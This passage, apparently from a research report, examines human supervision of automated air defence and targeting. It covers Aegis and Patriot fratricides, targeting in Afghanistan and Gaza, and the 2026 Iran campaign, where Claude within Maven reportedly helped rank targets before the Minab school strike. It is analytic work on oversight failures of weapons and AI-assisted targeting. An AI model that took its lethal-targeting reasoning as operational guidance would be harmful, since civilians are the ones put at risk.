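- the time from the start of a systemic fault to the first restriction, and the false engagements in between
- reports of faults that did not exist
- how well commanders could predict what their own settings would do
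- how much control people felt they had, separately from all the rest

*Beyond detection rate* explains that detection rates alone can mislead because they leave out false reports. An officer who reports a fault every ten minutes will catch nearly all the faults, even if many of those reports are false.

Such an experiment would require a lot of simulator time. To distinguish a crew role that catches 80 percent of systemic faults from one that catches 60 percent, with a 5 percent chance of a false positive and 80 percent power, researchers would need about 82 faults in each role. If one four-hour shift in four contained a fault, comparing approval with monitoring would take about 660 shifts, or 2,600 hours. Putting a fault in every shift would cut this to about 660 hours, but faults are easier to notice when they are common. The researchers could measure this effect by running a smaller group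 at a realistic fault rate.

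## What automated air defence has shown since the 1980s

Warships and missile batteries have combined preset rules with human supervision for about forty years. Their record shows what crews did with live missiles, though it can't replace a controlled experiment.

### Aegis doctrines

Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, links radar to computers and missile launchers, and can track and engage more than 100 targets at once. In a large attack, no crew could consider each target separately, so the commander selects "doctrines", rules that set Aegis's response to a given kind of object in a given area. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic explains in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022) that commanders mix doctrines, allowing more autonomy against one type of threat and keeping a person in the loop for another.

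Suppose a captain expects anti-ship missiles from the east, where airliners also fly. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second that first appears on radar 27 kilometres away will arrive in 90 seconds. The captain might therefore set one doctrine that lets Aegis fire by itself at objects that approach from the east below 100 metres, faster than 250 metres per second, and without sending a friendly signal. A second doctrine could require an order before Aegis fires at anything higher or slower.

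Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the four settings in his book *Army of None* (2018):

| Setting | What Aegis does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects and displays the data | Works through each engagement and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Carries out part of the engagement process | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Carries out more of the process | Must still act before a missile launches |
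| Auto-Special | Fires at whatever matches the doctrine | Watches, and can stop it |

Aegis is an autonomous weapon system only in its Auto-Special mode. Even then, according to Scharre, it cannot launch anything until someone turns a key that otherwise blocks all firing.

Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between picking one target and describing a class of targets in advance, as long as the data are equally good. That condition is hard to meet, because a commander who describes a class of targets has to foresee everything else that might match the description.

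### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is the US Army's truck-mounted defence against aircraft and missiles. The Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), an early manual, describes a battery whose only staffed post during an air battle is a shelter on the back of a truck, where an officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles. The software gives each track a label, such as "friend", "unknown" or "hostile", and ranks the targets.

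In semi-automatic mode, operators select a target and engage it. In automatic mode, the system does both, while operators "primarily monitor engagements" and can override it. Identification has its own automatic and manual modes, so a crew can approve every launch but leave identification to the software. The "Confirm" button that The Strategist cites as proof of a human in the loop exists only in semi-automatic mode.

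In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. He thinks the mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which works at lower altitudes among friendly and civilian aircraft. An Aegis captain can choose a setting for each kind of threat, but Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

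When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to handle each step. The Army came out of the war very confident in that mode. Hawley warned of the risks in a 1992 paper, but over the following years the Army reduced its crews' training and experience.

### Iran Air Flight 655

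On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with the ship's recordings. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing along a civil air route and sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew believed an F-14 fighter was descending towards them. One sailor had reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still set to the airport's position after the airliner had left and picked up another aircraft there. Others then called out that the plane was losing height. The ship sent several radio warnings and got no answer.

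In 1988, Captain Will Rogers of the USS Vincennes had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He gave the order and turned the firing key, and the ship's Aegis system did not choose the target.

Fogarty's team found that Aegis had worked as designed. They blamed stress, task fixation, and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack it expected. They judged that Rogers had acted reasonably on what his crew told him, and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly over a battle. They also recommended better displays, because the large screens did not show altitude and sailors had to read it from a small panel of numbers.

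This case supports Santoro more than any other here. The people deciding were hurried and late, and the machine's data were more accurate than their beliefs. But the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and judged it no threat. The case also doesn't show that a preset rule would have spared the airliner, because that would have depended on what the rule required for a climbing aircraft that didn't answer the radio.

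### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery detected it and displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading directly for the battery. The battery's crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. According to FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 radar tracks.

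The crew had followed the rules, as the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) makes clear. This summary of the British inquiry lists contributory factors on both sides:

- The software recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria covered many types from around the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, to fit the known threat from Iraq.
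- The rules of engagement let the battery fire in self-defence on the strength of that label.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not concentrated on false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.
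- Nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted form of IFF, which all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't show.
- Planners had sent aircraft home along a route that ignored the Patriot batteries.

US Central Command emphasised the transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different fixes. A working transponder would have saved this Tornado, while narrower criteria would have protected both it and later aircraft whose transponders failed.

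The broad criteria were especially dangerous because friendly aircraft were so common over Iraq, where UPI (2003) reported more than 1,000 every day. If one in 1,000 sent no reply and briefly flew like an anti-radiation missile, the software would have mistaken an aircraft for a missile every day. Most of its reports of anti-radiation missiles would then have been wrong, unless Iraq fired real ones at least that often.

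The crew's approval added little because, as in Santoro's argument, they knew hardly more than the system did. But the error they approved came from criteria that someone had set in advance. Nor was the crew's ignorance inevitable, since the British board thought a fuller view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. Hawley reports that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready.

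On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor turned on its seeker as it neared the expected target and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

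Hawley says ballistic missile engagements often leave too little time for a higher headquarters to authorise a shot, but he doesn't say how many seconds the director had.

The official explanation of the Navy jet's loss is less detailed than the one for the Tornado. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings and disciplined nobody. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the published summary blamed two batteries for mistaking the jet for an Iraqi missile and found that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but did not explain the mistake. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. He considers the recommendation unfair because the crews did what the Army had trained them to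 do.

The detailed account of events therefore depends largely on Hawley, who studied the shootings for the Army but had been warning about automatic mode for a decade. If he is right, the commanders' extra human check failed because a single order both prepared the launchers and let them fire. A separate order to fire would have given the director the second look the commanders wanted.

### What changed after 2003

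The Air Force, which controls when Patriot may fire, responded to White's death by withdrawing the batteries' authority to engage, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the invasion. The restriction prevented further false engagements, but Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned how many threats it would have let through.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. It also criticised poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors, SpaceNews reported. The panel called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had won the support needed to fix it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

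Training had contributed too. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach operators to question the system's labels. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that Patriot can be wrong. But the Army did not lengthen training substantially, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. The British Ministry of Defence was introducing an IFF check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

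Hawley provides the closest evidence on whether the American changes worked. In later tests of Patriot software, he writes, crews still made the same kinds of errors as in 2003, particularly when events departed from the script. He gives no rates, so readers can't tell whether the problem shrank. The Army has had opportunities to measure this, including a user test of new Patriot software that ran from May 2012 to January 2013, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. Simulators can also present crews with many friendly aircraft, so testers could compare how many the crews attack before and after a change in training.

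The Defense Science Board wanted operators to do more, which conflicts with part of Hawley's diagnosis. He calls reliable human supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". In his experience, a poorly trained crew leaves Patriot fully automated in practice, whatever the official mode. He also accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm people who tried to control each engagement. Aegis suggests a way to reconcile the two views, by requiring human approval for anything that could be an aircraft and letting the system fire on its own only at objects that are clearly ballistic missiles. That rule would not have saved White, because the false track was labelled a ballistic missile.

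### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American jet. The ship was directing air defence in the Red Sea for the strike group of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking with drones and missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe the findings of the Navy's investigation.

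That evening the ship lost Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, for about three hours. The connection returned, but the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was also faulty, and the sailors on watch didn't know it. They believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. When two Super Hornets approached the carrier, the ship's crew first classified them as "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

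Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. in the Navy's standard time, the Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two jets. The first jet's crew ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had called an enemy missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain still had not ordered anyone to cease fire.

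Investigators called the Gettysburg captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. They also found that people at several levels could have prevented the shooting. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists only human causes: too little training together, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the group. The Gettysburg had sailed with the group for seven of the 45 days before the shooting.

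The equipment faults were at least as important for the question of monitoring. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board", not just on cruisers, which made it a systemic failure in the strict sense. The Gettysburg's IFF had already broken down several times during the deployment, but the crew did not properly report the failures to their superiors. Somebody who compared fault records from several ships might have found the common cause before anyone fired. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on fixing Aegis and started 15 training initiatives, but it has published no figures on whether crews now make fewer such mistakes.

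### Losses in the 2026 war with Iran

On 2 March 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. Central Command first said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had hit them, which suggested a missile battery. By the next day, people familiar with the case suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18 instead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

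An American F-16 crashed on 4 December after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, Toropin (2026) reported two days later in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. The Pentagon now uses that phrase instead of "friendly fire". The F-16's pilot was in good condition, and the investigation was still under way.

If these early accounts are right, aircraft fired on other aircraft in both cases. The cases would then provide little evidence about supervising a system like Patriot or Aegis, although they would show that crews without such a system also misidentify their allies.

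### Where the faults lay

The table sorts the main faults in the four investigated cases by the kind of judgment that failed. The classification is an interpretation, since none of the inquiries used these categories.

| Case | Fault | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Large screens did not show altitude | Design |
| Vincennes | A sailor linked another aircraft's code to the airliner | Individual decision; design, because the equipment made the slip easy |
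| Vincennes | The captain fired on his crew's false reports | Individual decision |
| Tornado | Criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad | Design or parameter setting, depending on who could change them |
| Tornado | Self-defence rules relied on that label | Parameter setting |
| Tornado | Unencrypted IFF codes were missing | Parameter setting; monitoring, because nobody corrected it |
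| Tornado | The crew fired without waiting for more evidence | Individual decision, shaped by training |
| F/A-18 | Interference created a false missile track | Design; monitoring |
| F/A-18 | Making launchers ready also released them to fire | Design, parameter setting and individual decision |
| Gettysburg | IFF failed without the watch knowing | Design; monitoring |
| Gettysburg | The captain ordered fire on friendly jets | Individual decision |
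| Gettysburg | Nobody ordered a cease-fire for almost five minutes | Monitoring; individual decision |

Individual decisions contributed to all four cases, but in each one an earlier problem had made the wrong decision look right. Some causes don't fit the table, such as the Patriot crew's missing radio equipment, which was a supply problem, and the Gettysburg's long separation from its group, which was a scheduling problem.

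Training is the hardest to classify. The Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the system long before the Tornado appeared, which in effect set how readily they would fire, much as a commander sets a threshold in software. Other operators who trusted the system as much would have fired too.

Design and individual decisions also overlap more as systems improve. Davidovic points out that when operators reject correct advice in tests, developers often change the display until the operators accept it. In her example, operators doubt a correct recommendation because something beside the target looks like a school bus, so the developers remove that detail from the display. The operators then make more correct decisions, but the developers have made part of each decision for them. A clearer altitude display on the Vincennes would still have been worth having, because it would have shown the crew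 evidence against their belief. The change in Davidovic's example removes evidence that operators could have used to question the system's advice.

### What accident reports leave out

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly jets, a rate of 18 percent that researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory later called unacceptable. The other nine appear to have destroyed Iraqi missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 52 percent.

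Patriot looks far safer when the two losses are compared with all the aircraft flying over Iraq. At 1,000 aircraft a day, about three weeks of fighting gives more than 20,000 aircraft-days, so the loss rate is less than one per 10,000 aircraft-days. That figure understates the risk because many of those aircraft never came near a battery, and neither rate measures how well the operators judged.

Accident inquiries alone cannot show how well individual approval works, because crews' refusals to fire seldom lead to an investigation. Suppose the software wrongly labelled 20 friendly aircraft as missiles and the crews refused to fire at 18 of them. They would have caught 90 percent of its errors. If it had mislabelled only two and the crews had fired at both, they would have caught none. In either case, two aircraft would have been shot down and two inquiries would have followed.

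Near misses can also be ignored or go unrecorded. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of Patriot "close calls" with friendly aircraft in 1991, but the Army still trusted automatic mode. In 2003, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot attacked the radar. The incident became part of the public record because the radar was damaged. If the pilot had flown on, it might never have become public.

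*Meaning-less Human Control* examines operators' role in targeting through the Patriot shootdowns and the downing of three airliners: Iran Air 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian flight over Iran in 2020. These cases can show how supervision fails but not how often, because all of them ended in a shootdown. Studies of disasters may also overlook a system that fails to fire at a real attacker if the attacker misses.

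Inquiries have limits too, because investigators know which aircraft was friendly, and the evidence for this looks more obvious to them than it did to the crew. Armed forces also investigate themselves. In 1992, Admiral William Crowe, who had been the top US military officer in 1988, acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired, contrary to the original official account. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in the Gettysburg report, including who was punished.

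To estimate how often human supervision of Aegis and Patriot works, researchers would have to sample ordinary watches as well as accidents. For each object, they would establish what it really was and compare the system's label, the settings in force and anything the crew did to change the outcome. The systems already record much of the data needed, but armed forces would probably keep it secret, since an enemy could use it to find out what the systems let through.

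## What targeting in Afghanistan, Gaza and Iran shows

Air defence crews have seconds or minutes to judge a fast-moving object. Forces that attack people and buildings on the ground usually have longer, but civilians live around their targets and often look much like them. Three campaigns offer evidence on how much the final approval matters in such attacks, though the sources vary widely in quality. Analysts working under a US government contract studied Afghanistan. Much of what outsiders know about targeting software in Gaza comes from journalists, and much of what they know about American targeting in Iran comes from anonymous officials.

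### Planning changes in Afghanistan

The American research organisation CNA (2018) used the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq to argue that diplomats and campaigners expect too much of the person who fires the weapon. About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan occurred because troops mistook civilians for fighters and aimed at them. A rule that a person must approve each attack couldn't have prevented these casualties, because a person had approved those attacks.

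The international force in Afghanistan had been trying for years to reduce civilian casualties through rules. In 2005 the Afghan president, Hamid Karzai, secured a set of rules for approving operations, known as the "Karzai 12". The force's commander issued a directive in 2007, and the command redrafted it in 2008. High-profile incidents continued, including one at Bala Balouk in May 2009 that killed at least 26 civilians, by American estimates.

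General Stanley McChrystal, the force's new commander, then put much more weight on protecting Afghans. Planners began to look for risks to civilians before each operation and to prepare alternatives. They might put snipers in key positions beforehand, so that troops under fire would have less need for artillery or bombs. Intelligence staff gave more attention to "pattern of life", a record of what civilians normally do in a place, so that troops would be less likely to mistake ordinary activity for a threat.

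The force caused fewer civilian casualties over time. CNA found no apparent harm to missions and no increase in friendly casualties, and says some missions became more effective. It credits much of the improvement to troops having fewer decisions to make under pressure.

This is the best field evidence for moving judgment to an earlier stage, but it doesn't isolate the effect of doing so. New guidance, better training, different planning and a commander who cared about the problem all came at about the same time. The amount and location of the fighting may have changed too. The finding of "no apparent cost" also may not account for insurgents who escaped when planners chose a smaller weapon, because such escapes are hard to count. Researchers could have learned more by comparing civilian casualties per operation among units that adopted the new planning at different times.

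The earlier directives were also decisions that commanders made in advance, and they failed to stop the high-profile incidents, so deciding early doesn't guarantee a good decision.

The changes after 2009 also differ from the presets that Santoro recommends, because a person still decides whether to fire. A sniper in the right place gives a platoon leader an alternative to an air strike, and a record of normal activity gives the leader something to check a suspicion against. CNA's evidence therefore supports a commander's planning for a single operation more than it supports a threshold that software applies to everyone.

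### Mistakes that continued

American troops kept making serious mistakes after the reforms began. In February 2010, a US Special Forces team in Uruzgan province was waiting for daylight when it received intelligence that an attack was coming. A Predator drone found two large cars driving towards the team and followed them for about three and a half hours. A pickup truck joined them on the way. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the Americans.

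Analysts watching the drone's video from another site told the Predator crew that there were children in the vehicles, but the analysts had no direct link to the team on the ground. The crew gave the team more aggressive descriptions, and the team never learned that the analysts had seen children. Helicopters attacked the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people running away in the bright clothing that Afghan women often wear.

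Slowing the approval alone probably wouldn't have helped, since the Americans had already watched for hours. Someone needed to give the analysts a line to the team, or to order that any report of children reach the person approving the strike. Either measure would have been set in advance, but to improve the approval rather than replace it. The pilots' last look was also an individual judgment, and it probably saved some people, though it came too late for many of the victims.

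If other drone crews also made scenes sound more threatening than the analysts had described, monitoring might have exposed the weakness earlier. A reviewer could have noticed the pattern by comparing the analysts' messages with the crews' radio calls over many missions.

In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people who seemed to be digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the post every day of the previous week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four. The youngest was 6 and the oldest 17. They had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

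A pattern-of-life record showing that girls cut grass on that ridge might have prevented this. Waiting might have prevented it too, because people gathering grass eventually carry it home. A week of attacks had made the soldiers less cautious. They had good reason to expect another attack, but they couldn't tell from the earlier ones who was on the ridge.

### Target lists in Gaza

Armed forces that use software to propose targets also face a problem of volume. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) names three systems that Israel has used in Gaza: Habsora (the Gospel), Lavender and Where's Daddy. According to investigative reporting cited in the paper, Habsora recommended places to bomb, including the homes of junior operatives, in greater numbers than any team of human analysts could. Israeli officers formally have the power to approve or veto each recommendation,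 so the software counts as decision support.

Nobody outside the Israeli military can check these accounts the way they could check a published inquiry. Some of the most serious claims are disputed, including that officers spent only seconds on each target and worked under numerical limits for civilian deaths. The accounts are therefore weak evidence of how well Israeli officers reviewed targets, but they do raise the question of how much careful review could achieve in any such system if the rules behind the target list were permissive.

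Küsters and Conradie quote an estimate by Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University that only around 90 percent of the targets identified were legitimate. Such a figure depends on who counts as a legitimate target. If a force decides that even the lowest-ranking member of an armed group is a target, the measured accuracy of the same list rises without any change to the software. The threshold rule implies that a commander who wants more names can also lower the cut-off score and accept that a smaller share will be correct. An officer who sees one name at a time may not notice either change.

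An invented example shows how much the rules can matter. Suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes on people in their homes, 100 of the targets are misidentified civilians, and each strike kills the target and three civilian bystanders:

- If officers approve everything, 3,100 civilians die.
- If officers spot every misidentified target and cancel those strikes, 2,700 civilians die.
- If officers again approve everything, but commanders allow attacks only when the target is away from home and this cuts the average to half a bystander per strike, 600 civilians die.

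Officers who check nothing under the stricter rule thus kill far fewer civilians than officers who identify every target perfectly under the looser one. But under the stricter rule, some real targets would escape while the force waited for them to leave home. However carefully officers checked names, commanders would still have to decide whether those escapes were acceptable.

The example assumes that officers check only the target's identity. If they could also refuse a strike because of the family inside, they could save many more people. But each officer would then be choosing a limit on civilian deaths, and two officers might choose very different ones. Commanders could avoid that by setting a strict limit and asking officers to check each strike against it.

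Real figures suggest the same, though much less clearly. Küsters and Conradie cite a 2025 Guardian article whose headline gives a civilian death rate of 83 percent in the Gaza war, based on the Israeli military's own data, or nearly five civilians killed for each fighter. If nine in ten targets were legitimate, mistaken identity would explain only a small part of that toll. But the death rate covers the whole war, including attacks in which software may have played no part, so nobody can use it to calculate the effect of Habsora or Lavender.

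The effect of the software is also hard to separate from the effect of the decision to bomb more. The scholar Yagil Levy, whom Küsters and Conradie quote, argued in December 2023 that generating targets rapidly with AI had further reduced the army's caution. That is plausible, since an officer with a long queue of targets has less time to consider each one. But commanders who had already decided to accept more civilian deaths might also have killed many people using a list that analysts wrote by hand.

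Slower approval could still prevent some of the identification errors, especially if the officer had a source of information that the software didn't use. Monitoring could help too, if staff investigated a random sample of past strikes. But monitoring for failures won't catch harm that commanders have accepted. If the rules permit an attack on a junior operative at home with the family inside, a watch officer who compares the system's behaviour with the rules will find nothing wrong.

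### Maven and the first days in Iran

The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that contains Anthropic's model Claude. A former senior defence official described the process in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Specialist analysts at two intelligence agencies designate buildings as possible targets, often years in advance, and enter them in databases. Military planners then use Maven to draw up lists from those databases, sometimes with help from AI tools such as Claude. They can rank the entries by, for example, distance or the probability of destroying the target.

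Accounts of Claude's role differ in emphasis. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and that US forces hit more than 3,000 within days. The New York Times (2026) says Claude helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets. Both accounts can be true if "suggesting" a target often meant picking an entry that analysts had added to the database long before.

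Many officers can review targets at once, so a rate of a thousand suggestions in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone spent on an approval. If 50 officers shared the list, each would have 20 targets, or 36 minutes per target in a 12-hour shift. The rate does show how much checking the force needed to organise, preferably before the war started.

### The school at Minab

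On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that documents civilian harm, identified at least 157 dead by name. At least 123 were children, and none of the children whose ages it found was older than 13.

The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy, and its building had once been part of that base. A fence went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. The New York Times found satellite images showing that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the school had three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The building's walls were blue and pink. Just Security notes that the school also had a "years-long online presence".

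According to people briefed on a preliminary US inquiry, officers at Central Command made the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which still labelled the building as military. American intelligence staff and commanders appear to have had several chances to correct the label:

- **In 2019**, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, says that the tool had no link to the official target database.
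- **In later reviews**, staff kept revalidating the building as a target, according to a letter from Senator Tim Kaine to the defence secretary, Kaine (2026), which draws on public reporting.
- **When planners considered the strike**, officers should have used recent satellite images to update the old data. People briefed on the inquiry told the Times in March that it had not yet established why nobody had.
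- **When commanders approved the target lists**, they bypassed database warnings that some of the intelligence was badly out of date. They did so for "expediency", according to two of the sources quoted by Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July.

Kaine writes that the department failed to heed the analyst's concerns, but on the Decoder's account the people who built the target list may never have seen them. How to prevent a repeat depends on which happened. Staff who read the note and ignored it made a bad decision about one building, but if they couldn't see it, the designers of the tools had left a gap that could hide corrections to many other targets. In another discrepancy, The Washington Post (2026) reports that the building appeared on the target list as a factory.

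The inquiry's findings are still not public. A general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, but the command had not released it by July. As of its October update, Airwars had recorded no official admission of responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress in May only that the incident "correlated" with a US strike. Nearly everything more specific comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to another agency. But satellite images independently confirm the fence and the playground, and experts have identified fragments of an American Tomahawk missile at the site.

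### Old data, human error and AI

The outdated label is the best supported of the reported causes. The Times compared it with the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which also began with bad location data. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that year that "database maintenance" had suffered because the agency's staff were spread too thin. Similar neglect may explain the error at Minab. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which was concentrating on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. Harici, citing an earlier CNN report, adds that updating records of fixed sites was a low priority.

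The strike could have been prevented despite the old data, because people had procedures for catching such errors. Former military officials told Semafor that "humans — not AI" were to blame, according to Military Times. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* summarises the same reporting, according to which analysts either missed the changes in the satellite images or never entered the school in the databases.

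The investigators asked whether an AI model or other data-processing software had caused the mistake. Officials told the Times that this was unlikely and that human error was the more likely cause, but this view was preliminary and could change in the full report. Claude or another program may have moved the building up a list, though no such finding has been reported. Even then, the program would have been ranking a building that people had already labelled as a target.

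Küsters and Conradie nevertheless write that it appears "increasingly certain" that Claude, working within Maven, identified the school as a target. This claim goes well beyond the reported findings, and the headline of one of the two articles they cite for it suggests that blaming AI distracted from something more worrying.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. The Minab strike supports their doubt about human approval, but it does not yet show that the problem is specific to AI. People reportedly approved the target after bypassing a warning about its data, a mistake they could also have made with a paper list.

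### What could have saved the school

By bypassing the warnings, the commanders in effect lowered the standard for how recent the evidence had to be for many targets at once. Any officer who then approved individual strikes was working under that looser standard. This is a problem for Santoro's proposal, because the people at the system level chose speed even though they had the authority and the information to be careful.

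A stricter setting could have blocked the strike. For example, the software could keep a building off a strike list unless someone had checked it against images from the past month. A senior officer might be able to override the rule, but only for one named building at a time and with a written reason, because commanders in a hurry would soon use an option that cleared every warning with one click.

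Such a rule would have taken many targets off the first day's list. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that analysts could not update everything in time. They may still have had time to check the most important targets. If each check took half an hour, 100 analysts could have covered 1,000 targets in five hours, and the two agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at military commands. The planners could also have postponed strikes on any unchecked buildings, since a naval building, unlike a missile launcher, can't be moved during the delay.

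A slower approval would have helped only if the reviewer had used the time to look at something other than the label. An officer who studied the database entry for an hour would still have read that the building was military, but could have seen the sports field in a recent image within minutes or found the school online. Either check required only an instruction to look, not special skill or a secret source. This is a clear exception to Santoro's premise that a reviewer knows no more than the system does.

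A delay of an hour or two might also have saved lives by luck. The school had begun sending pupils home because the war had started, and many parents told reporters that they had half an hour or less to collect them. A later strike might have hit a nearly empty building, but the same error would have remained in the database.

The missiles struck on the first morning, so monitoring Maven's output during the war would have come too late, but monitoring the database beforehand could have worked. Suppose staff had picked 100 old entries at random and compared them with new images. If 2 percent of all the old entries were wrong, the staff would have had an 87 percent chance of finding at least one error. They probably wouldn't have picked the school, but a single bad entry might have convinced commanders that the warnings deserved attention.

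After the strike, the US military also had a chance to look for other buildings with the same fault. It finished the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week. The third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace it, because the incident needed a review independent of the agencies involved in the strike.

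The need for an independent investigation is a good reason to keep those agencies from judging their own conduct, but not to keep the lessons from people who are still choosing targets. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews with the service members involved, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran.

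## What law and policy require at each level, and who answers for failure

Whether anyone answers for a strike like the one at Minab depends partly on what duties people had beforehand. Three texts set out such duties for autonomous weapons in some detail. Only one is in force, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which is the main American policy and binds only the Pentagon. The second is a defence bill that would add to the directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved it in June 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) summarises it. The third is a December 2025 draft from the UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS.

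| | US directive | Senate committee's bill | UN draft |
|---|---|---|---|
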